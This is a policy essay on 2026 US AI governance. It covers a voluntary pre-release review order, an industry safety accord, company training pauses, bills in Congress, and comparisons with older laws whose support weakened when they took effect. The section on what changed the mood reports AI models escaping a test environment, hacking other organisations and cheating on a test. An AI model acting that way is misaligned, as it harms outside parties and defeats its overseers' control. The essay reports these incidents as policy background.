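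Thirty days would give testers some time to repeat such a result and look for the cause. Ninety days might also let the developer fix the problem and the testers check the fix. Even 90 days may be too short for slow work such as Anthropic's laboratory trials on biological risks. These are estimates, and much depends on how many models arrive at once. An office testing six models in 90 days may have no more time for each than an office testing two in 30 days.

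### Restrictions outside the voluntary scheme

Within four weeks of the signing, the government had restricted two companies' models without using the new framework, which wasn't yet ready. It effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small, government-vetted group. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, 13 days after confirming the limits.

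On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the framework voluntary "in name only".

This overstates what the order does, because the order grants no power to impose export controls. In practice, though, a company deciding whether to accept a voluntary test now knows that the government may restrict its model anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that developers could lose their flagship products with little notice and under criteria the public has never seen.

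Sacks's warning that voluntary review might become compulsory therefore looks more plausible than it did in May. But cancelling the order wouldn't have removed the powers the government used in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued in May that without settled rules the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case.

### The framework that companies saw and the public didn't

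The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, officials reviewed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that those present agreed to it. The companies' role in writing it is unclear. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen only an early version.

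The publicly known details of the framework come from unnamed sources, mainly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It reportedly covers closed-source models, which outsiders can't download, with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Models under review stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them.

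Nolan takes "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If that is right, the window delays the release and also limits the company's use of its newest model for its own work.

Leaving out open models exempts some of the competitors that worry Washington most, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The exemption could help open developers by sparing them the wait, or hurt them if customers prefer models that look government-approved. Smaller companies that officials didn't invite couldn't easily judge which was more likely, because they hadn't seen the rules.

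The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this didn't oblige the administration to "broadcast" the framework. In September, 28 groups from left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold some parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were also facing a lawsuit over the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether companies were giving the government 30 days, or any time at all.

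### Whether the number of days was the real objection

OpenAI backed the May draft, according to a Semafor source familiar with the matter, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly in the faction that wanted Trump to sign it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley called for a bill that would do the same, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

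Trump refused to sign a text with a 90-day period and then signed nearly the same text with a 30-day period, which is the best evidence that length was the real objection. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. Companies had also reportedly asked for 14 days, so some cared about the length.

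The scheme was voluntary and 90 days was the maximum, so a company could have offered the government two weeks under either text. The higher maximum could still have mattered, since officials might have come to expect the full 90 days and regarded a company that offered less as uncooperative.

Most of the other reported objections had little to do with the number of days. One was that a voluntary review could become mandatory, which is as true of a 14-day review as of a 90-day one. Some in industry also questioned why the Treasury should lead work on software weaknesses, and whether companies could still share models with allied governments during the window. The signed order kept the Treasury's role and left the question about allies open. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win" for the industry and wrote that the fear of compulsory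 review remained.

The length was a real complaint, and probably the easiest to settle because the two sides could bargain over a number, but it doesn't explain the cancellation well. Sacks seems to have objected mainly to giving the government a regular role before release, and the signed order kept that role. It is less clear why Trump accepted it 12 days later.

It is also hard to show that any particular company went back on its support. OpenAI apparently didn't. xAI would be the clearest case, because it signed a testing agreement 16 days before Musk reportedly lobbied against the order, but Musk denies lobbying against it. By August, the companies at the White House had agreed to a review window twice as long as the one the industry had reportedly wanted, and possibly to limits on their own staff's access. The June restrictions may have made this easier to accept, since a 30-day review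 hurts a developer less than having its best model taken off the market.

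## The September 2026 White House accord and the pauses by AI companies

By August 2026 the leading US developers had agreed to a voluntary government review of their newest models. In the autumn, six companies went further and promised to let outside auditors check their safety controls. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also held back some of their training. These companies accepted costs instead of resisting them, although they have yet to bear most of the audit costs.

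### What changed the mood

In late July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, as Stan reported. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to McNeil.

The models did this before release, so a government check shortly before launch could have come too late. The incidents also had outside victims, which made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that AI safety mattered much less in US politics in June and July than by October, after the incidents and public warnings from AI companies' employees.

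### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the accord.

The accord sets out four voluntary steps on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board will then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The external auditor checks a company's procedures, whereas the government tester under the June executive order checks a model.

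Companies could use the word "robust" for very different controls. To stop a model from reaching the internet during a test, one company might disconnect the machines, while another might record the traffic and have someone read the logs once a week.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist who doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing".

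### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took on setting them. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and met the six companies on 3 December. The first two columns of the table below follow *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third lists questions that the published commitments appear to leave to the companies.

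| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a project |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the full controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
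| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by independent members of the board | Whether anyone outside will see the result |

The July incidents clearly influenced the wording. The controls must ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The first deadlines came only four weeks after the meeting, but a company can meet them easily. It has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could choose a firm it likes, sign a contract on the last day of the year and schedule the audit for 2028. The EU code of practice is much more specific about what outside evaluators may see and publish.

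Most of the compliance costs are therefore still unknown. An auditor who only reads policy documents is inexpensive and sees few secrets, while one who inspects training runs and security systems learns things competitors would like to know. If an unfavourable audit can't delay a release, the company loses no time. The legal exposure is also unclear, since an injured third party might try to use a critical audit report in court.

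Early signs mostly suggest that the companies will comply. All six took part in the meeting and accepted dates. The main hedge is that companies "will aim to" hold the board review by the end of January. But no deadline had fallen by early December, so compliance had not yet been tested.

### What the companies' own pauses cost

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

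The eleven-day pause was short, but close in length to the 14-day review that some companies had reportedly preferred in May. It affected more of the company's work than a pre-release review would, because it also stopped training.

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The extra time was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

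A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a competitor. Anthropic had cited competition in February when it dropped its implied promise to pause, so the delay shows that it was still willing to give up some of its lead. However, outsiders can't check the original schedule or whether other work would have delayed the training anyway.

The effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff could keep finding better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also depends on the group's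 assumptions about how fast AI will speed up AI research, which people who expect slower progress would reject.

Anthropic gave up six weeks in its schedule, while the world may have gained two to three days to prepare, according to the forecast. A company can therefore make a real sacrifice without adding much safety, at least as measured by delay. The forecast doesn't count better security for the weights, which would be a separate benefit.

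Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland considers the wait the more useful of the two measures if Anthropic keeps it up. If applied throughout a period of very fast progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

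*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such a waiting period for the whole industry, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The difference makes sense if the main drawback of waiting is losing ground to rivals, because a law would make the rivals wait too. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much delay companies would accept from a regulator, especially since a company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to start and stop.

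### Three proposals in Congress

Legislators had begun work on a federal law before the July incidents. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act. It required audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

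By early December there were three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
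| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approach to release | Government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
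| Distinctive provision | Least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act covers a model's use inside the company as well as its public release, so it could apply to accidents like those in July. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how many resources the developer puts into them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If developers release a new model about every three months, each could release about six in that time.

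The stronger text may lose Republican votes. Obernolte led the July bill but has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although she has said they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Obernolte had supported a law that replaced state rules, and the revised bill lets stronger state rules stand, so his absence isn't necessarily a breakdown in consensus.

### How companies respond to approval and liability

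The newest proposals are only days old, so companies' earlier statements are the best guide to the industry's response. Anthropic's record is the most detailed and the least consistent.

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios headlined its report *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The same worry applies to the White House accord if companies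 can choose their own auditors.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had used export controls to force it to take two models offline. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had used and what recourse companies had. But protection from arbitrary orders doesn't explain the whole draft, which directed the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft didn't direct the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

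The draft fits the definition of a breakdown, since Anthropic had endorsed a government power to block models and then proposed a much narrower one. After criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. In his November essay, Amodei moved back towards his June position. He supported a government power to block both releases and internal training, with a "well-defined administrative process", and said states should be free to go further in most areas.

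Amodei wants developers to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that obeying AI regulations shouldn't shield them from liability. The SAFE AI Act may go further. Suppose a developer isolates a model as carefully as anyone knows how, and the model still escapes and destroys a hospital's records. The developer might owe nothing under Amodei's rule, but would have to pay under the SAFE AI Act if the Act doesn't require fault.

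OpenAI has been less specific. Hashim and colleagues report that in the week the bills appeared, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". This is nominal support, and it leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a licence or the proposed liability.

### Whether incidents make costs acceptable

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that safety incidents lead companies to pause. The company stopped its most important work for eleven days after a model got internet access it shouldn't have had. Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused it. The July incidents may still have made the delay easier to justify to staff and investors.

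Incidents also seem to have made legislators willing to propose stricter rules. The June draft would have overridden state laws, while none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. But Democrats won control of Congress between June and December, which could explain much of the change.

The accord is better evidence that incidents make promises easier. It came two months after the hacks and contained little that companies weren't already doing or hadn't already promised. Anthropic's draft bill also came after the incidents, including the company's own, when the danger had become more obvious. It still proposed tight limits on the government's power to stop a release, and Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July.

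After an incident, a company is probably most willing to accept burdens that it controls and that address the specific failure. OpenAI could end its pause once it had dealt with the problem. It is much less clear whether any of the six companies would accept an open-ended burden imposed by someone else, such as an auditor who finds a safeguard inadequate when a new model is ready for release.

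## Earlier laws whose support weakened when they took effect

In 2002, Congress voted almost unanimously to require US companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls and publish an opinion on them, a burden similar to the one the White House accord leaves vague. Larger companies have lived with this requirement for two decades, but regulators repeatedly postponed it for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

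AI laws are too new to show what happens to a postponed rule after ten years, but older laws can. The table compares the auditing law with three others that legislators passed by large majorities and then had trouble applying.

| Law | What prompted it | Vote | Original deadline | Start in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom | House 423–3, Senate 99–0 | June 2004 for larger companies, April 2005 for small ones | November 2004 for larger companies; small ones never needed the auditor's opinion |
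| US Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (2008) | Toy recalls | House 424–1, Senate 89–3 | February 2009 for lead testing | January 2012 |
| Train control mandate in the US Rail Safety Improvement Act (2008) | A collision that killed 25 people | Senate 74–24 | December 2015 | December 2020 |
| EU Deforestation Regulation (2023) | Forest loss linked to European consumption | Parliament 552–44, with 43 abstentions | December 2024 | Due in December 2026 |

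### Audits of company controls

Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Section 404(a) makes managers assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) makes the company's auditor test them too and give a separate opinion.

Congress left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In 2003 the SEC estimated that the managers' part would cost about $91,000 a year per company, or $1.24 billion in total. The SEC had already recalculated this figure after angry comments from companies, and CFO magazine noted that the estimate still left out additional auditors' fees.

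Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reports that 217 companies spent an average of $4.36 million on compliance in the first year, 48 times the SEC's estimate. Much of that gap arises because the SEC averaged over companies of all sizes, while those in the survey had average revenues of $5 billion. For them, $4.36 million was less than 0.1% of revenue. But the SEC still badly underestimated costs for large companies, which spent about $3.06 million each even without the auditors' fees.

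The companies had also guessed too low. Financial Executives International, the association behind the survey, had asked for forecasts in July 2004 and repeated its survey in later years:

| Year of compliance | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
| Companies' forecast for the first year | $3.14 million |
| First | $4.36 million |
| Second | About $3.8 million |
| Third | $2.9 million |
| Fourth | $1.7 million |

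The third-year figure comes from Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey*, and the second-year figure is inferred from the 23% fall that survey reported between the two years. The fourth-year figure comes from the *FEI Survey* (2008). The surveys questioned different groups of companies, so the steep downward trend is approximate. In the first year, complying with the rule cost 39% more than companies had forecast, but by the fourth it cost 46% less than that forecast. By then, companies had paid to set up their systems, and in 2007 the body that oversees auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary.

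Small companies had a more lasting problem. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, according to Fox News. That was nearly nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth over $1 billion. These fees cover the whole audit, and small companies would pay proportionally more for any audit, so Section 404 explains only part of the difference.

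The SEC responded by repeatedly giving small companies more time. Accounting Today reported that its chairman, Christopher Cox, eventually told Congress that costs would fall and that he opposed another delay. The SEC then kept its date for the managers' assessment but postponed the auditor's part again. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the requirement for an auditor's opinion.

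Some members of Congress also wanted to exempt mid-sized companies, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in public shares and advised against it. The staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to the Center for Audit Quality's summary (2011), and the evidence did not suggest that an exemption alone would encourage companies to list in the United States. Congress nevertheless created another exemption in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", which can go without the auditor's opinion for up to five years after listing. Ten years after the Act, the managers' duty applied to every public company, while the auditor's duty applied mostly to larger and older ones.

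GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. What investors lose when a company is exempt is less clear. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5% of ordinary small companies that were exempt had to make major corrections to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that weren't exempt. The rate was 4.0% for emerging growth companies, but they are generally younger, which could explain the difference.

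The SEC narrowed the requirement further in 2020, when it exempted more companies with low revenue. In May 2026 it proposed sorting public companies into two main groups and applying lighter rules to all those outside the top group (SEC (2026)). About 19% of companies would remain fully covered, though they account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the auditor's opinion, 58% of those that now need it.

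Congress first exempted companies because they were small, but the SEC's proposal would exempt some very large ones. A company would need five years of reporting before it could enter the top group, so the exemption would cover GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric and has about 75,000 employees and $144 billion in public shares. The SEC's argument has also shifted from the burden on small firms to persuading more companies to list, although GAO calls the effect of the 2012 exemptions on listings unclear.

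### Lead in children's products

Manufacturers recalled dozens of toys before Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The Act lowered the permitted lead content of children's products in stages and required manufacturers to have the products tested by an independent laboratory. It also covered goods already on the shelves. The Los Angeles Times article *Children's product sellers get 1-year reprieve on lead testing* reports that retailers would have had to dispose of anything manufacturers hadn't tested by 10 February 2009.

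There is much less evidence on total costs than there is for Section 404. Congress wrote the lead limits into the Act itself, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did not first have to weigh their costs against their benefits. Still, a fixed testing fee costs small makers more per item. To use invented figures, if a laboratory charged $300 to test one design of wooden train, a factory that made 100,000 of them would pay less than a cent per train, while a craftsman who made 50 would pay $6 per train.

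Toymakers, clothing manufacturers and publishers objected to the law, which also covered children's books. Until the CPSC clarified the rules, charity shops feared they would have to throw out all their children's clothes. On 30 January 2009, eleven days before the deadline, the two sitting commissioners agreed not to enforce certain testing and certification rules for a year (CPSC (2009)).

The CPSC extended this relief for lead content twice. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011) announced the second extension, which ran to the end of 2011 and excluded metal parts of children's jewellery. Commissioners approved it four to one, according to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2011). Claims Journal (2011) described the extension as help for small businesses and quoted Rachel Weintraub of the Consumer Federation of America warning that "safety isn't guaranteed".

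Only the testing had stopped, though. Companies could still face penalties for selling toys with too much lead, but parents had less assurance that anyone had checked them. The limit was due to fall from 300 parts per million to 100 on 14 August 2011, according to Safety+Health's *CPSC extends stay on lead testing toys*.

The lower limit also set a deadline after which stock that had been legal when it was made would be illegal to sell or resell. President Obama signed amendments two days before the deadline, according to Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli's *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2011). The amendments, *Public Law 112-28* (U.S. Congress, 2011), applied the new limit only to products made after the limit took effect. The House had passed them by 421 votes to 2, so almost nobody in Congress defended the original version.

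The amendments also exempted most second-hand goods from the lead limits and ordinary books from outside testing. Manufacturers with revenue of up to about $1 million a year still had to meet the limits, but for some of the rules, including the one on lead content, they no longer had to send a product to an outside laboratory if they made no more than 7,500 units of it.

Outside testing began for other makers in January 2012. The government's compilation of the *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) dates the last amendment to August 2011. Congress therefore made one correction, and both the 100 parts per million limit and the outside tests were still in place ten years after the Act.

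### Automatic brakes for trains

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on the main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system uses radio, satellite positioning and trackside equipment to stop a train automatically before it runs a red signal, takes a curve too fast or enters a section where people are working.

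The accident made a firm deadline much easier to pass, but the rail safety bill already had support. The House had passed an earlier version by 377 to 38 in October 2007, and accident investigators had been asking for such technology for decades.

In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the mandate would cost up to $13.2 billion over 20 years and prevent about $674 million in accident losses, or roughly $20 in costs for each dollar of benefit. The agency had to issue the rule anyway because Congress had already required it. Freight railroads alone later reported spending more than $10 billion. That figure mostly covers development and installation, while the official estimate also included maintenance, so the system probably cost more than predicted.

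Railroads had to develop much of the technology, get radio frequencies and make sure that one company's locomotives could work on another's track. The government also caused some of the delay. In 2013 the communications regulator stopped railroads from putting up thousands of antennas until it had decided how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites, which took about a year.

By 2015 most railroads were going to miss the deadline for installing the safety system. That May, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died in an accident that the system could have prevented. The deaths strengthened the case for the mandate. But in September, large freight railroads warned Congress that they would stop carrying passengers and the most toxic chemicals on the affected lines at the deadline, because running those trains without the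 system would be illegal. Many commuter trains use freight companies' track, and cities need chlorine, one of those chemicals, to treat drinking water.

The threat worked, and about two months before the deadline Congress moved it to the end of 2018. Railroads could get up to two more years if by then they had installed all the equipment, acquired the radio frequencies, trained staff and begun running the system on part of their network.

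The delay contributed to three deaths in December 2017, when an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Washington State where positive train control was not yet operating. In late December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. The railroads had completed the original mandate five years late, except for roughly 10,000 miles that the agency had excluded in 2012 by relaxing the tests for which track was covered.

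### Deforestation in supply chains

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, along with many products made from them. The company that first places these goods on the EU market must show that they don't come from land deforested after 2020 and file a statement giving the land's coordinates. A coffee importer, for example, has to know which farms grew its beans, and many of those farms are only a few acres.

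No single scandal prompted the law. Its supporters relied on estimates that European consumption causes about a tenth of the world's deforestation. The Commission forecast annual costs to companies of anywhere from under 200 million euros to over 2 billion, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Nobody can yet compare the forecast with the real cost, because the law's main duties have never applied.

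In late 2024 legislators postponed the start of the EU deforestation law by a year, to 30 December 2025 (WiseTech Academy). A year later they postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest (European Commission, *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*). The official reason for the second delay was partly that the computer system through which companies file their statements was unfinished. The European Parliament's *Deforestation law* explains that the extra year would leave time to improve it. Unfinished standards were likewise part of the official reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI.

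That only partly explains the length of the delay. According to Linklaters, the Commission had proposed keeping the 2025 date for large and medium-sized companies, with a grace period. Parliament and the governments instead adopted a full-year delay for everyone. E&E News reports that the Commission "bowed to pressure" after a backlash from member countries and right-wing lawmakers. Parliament also became more divided, approving the first delay by 546 votes to 97 and the second, with its other changes, by 405 to 242.

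Businesses were split too. Trellis reported that the second delay went "against the wishes of dozens of major companies". A chocolate maker that has already mapped the farms that supply its cocoa gains little from more time and loses its advantage over competitors that haven't started.

The same law permanently lightened some duties. Small producers need to file only a simple one-off declaration, and the rules no longer cover books, newspapers or printed pictures, according to ESG Today's *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Simplify, Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law*. Companies further along the supply chain also got relief. If an importer files a statement for a shipment of cocoa, the chocolate manufacturer that buys it has to keep the reference number, but the supermarket that sells the bars doesn't.

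Before the law took effect, legislators also ordered another review, due by April 2026. This could have led to a third postponement, but the Commission presented its report and new guidance as a way of "guaranteeing legal stability and predictability", in the text reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. The Brussels Times' *Key products excluded as EU rewrites deforestation law ahead of 2026 rollout* reports, however, that the Commission proposed further changes to the list of products.

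By September, exporters were being told to prepare for the law to take effect on January 1. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, wrote that a workshop for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt about the date. At the end of October the law was still on course, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). Neither delay changed the 2020 cutoff for deforestation, so once the rules apply, a farmer who cleared forest in 2022 still can't lawfully sell goods from that land in the EU. But the delays will have allowed two more years of sales from such land.

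### Why some delays ended and others became exemptions

None of these laws had a single outcome, because legislators treated different duties and different companies separately.

| Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Managers' assessment of controls, small companies | Delayed by nearly three years, then carried out |
| Auditor's opinion, small companies | Delayed by five years, then dropped |
| Outside lead tests, most manufacturers | Delayed by nearly three years, then carried out |
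| Outside lead tests, very small manufacturers | Permanently eased |
| Positive train control | Delayed by up to five years, then carried out |
| Deforestation checks, large companies | Delayed by two years, simplified, not yet started |
| Deforestation checks, small producers | Delayed by two years, permanently simplified |

The size of the compliance costs doesn't explain this pattern. Positive train control cost billions and had the worst official ratio of costs to benefits, but the railroads installed nearly all of it. Congress exempted small companies from the auditor's opinion, which would probably have cost most of them no more than a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

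A better explanation is whether time could solve the problem. Railroads needed equipment, software and radio frequencies, and could comply once they had them. Small companies struggled with audits because part of the cost stays the same however little a company earns. Waiting five years doesn't change that, so companies made the same complaint at each new deadline. Very small toymakers had the same problem. All three laws that covered many small businesses ended up with permanently lighter rules for them, while the train mandate applied to only about 40 railroads.

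The conditions attached to a delay probably mattered as well. Railroads had to show progress to get their last two years. Small companies got more time from the SEC whether or not they had prepared, and after several extensions they could reasonably expect another. The effect of these conditions is hard to separate from that of the difference in costs, since no government has tried both types of extension on the same rule.

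Companies that have already paid to comply with a law can come to defend it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of several major US reforms, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that reforms last when businesses and other groups make investments that depend on them. The companies that opposed the second deforestation delay fit that argument, although they lost. Large US companies had built their Section 404 systems by 2007, and Congress never removed the auditor's duty for them as a group. The SEC's 2026 proposal will test how far past spending protects a rule, because many of the companies it would exempt have been paying for the auditor's opinion for years.

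Legislators and regulators relaxed outside checks more readily than the standards those checks were meant to enforce. The CPSC suspended laboratory tests but kept the limits on lead, and small companies still have to assess their own controls, although no auditor has to confirm the result. This compromise appeals to legislators because they can truthfully say that the standard hasn't changed. But the check was often the expensive part, and it also gave outsiders a reason to believe the company.

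### Evidence from larger samples

These four laws were chosen because support for them weakened, so they can't show how often that happens. A list of laws that took effect on time would be just as easy to compile. The four cases can show that an outcome is possible and suggest reasons for it, but "two out of four" would be meaningless as a forecast for AI rules.

Larger studies exist, but none measures exactly this. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed the federal domestic programmes Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to be cut or ended when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since its creation. This fits the second deforestation delay fairly well, because voters had elected a more right-wing Parliament in 2024, but it fits the toy amendments badly, because nearly everyone in both parties voted for them.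 The comparison with safety rules is also limited because the study covered programmes that spend public money. People who receive a grant usually defend it, while people protected by a safety rule may never know it.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. Section 404 and positive train control, where the official estimates were apparently too low, therefore look like exceptions. The sample includes only rules that someone later studied, and these may not be typical.

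Their explanation also weakens the usual conclusion that regulation turns out to be a bargain. For the environmental and workplace rules, estimates of unit costs, such as the cost per ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Estimates of total costs were too high largely because regulators had overestimated how much effect the rules would have. A rule that removes half as much pollution as expected may well cost half as much, but it also provides only about half the benefit.

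## The cases compared and the explanations that fit

Like the older laws, the AI measures mostly lost some duties and kept others. The table compares the eight AI episodes.

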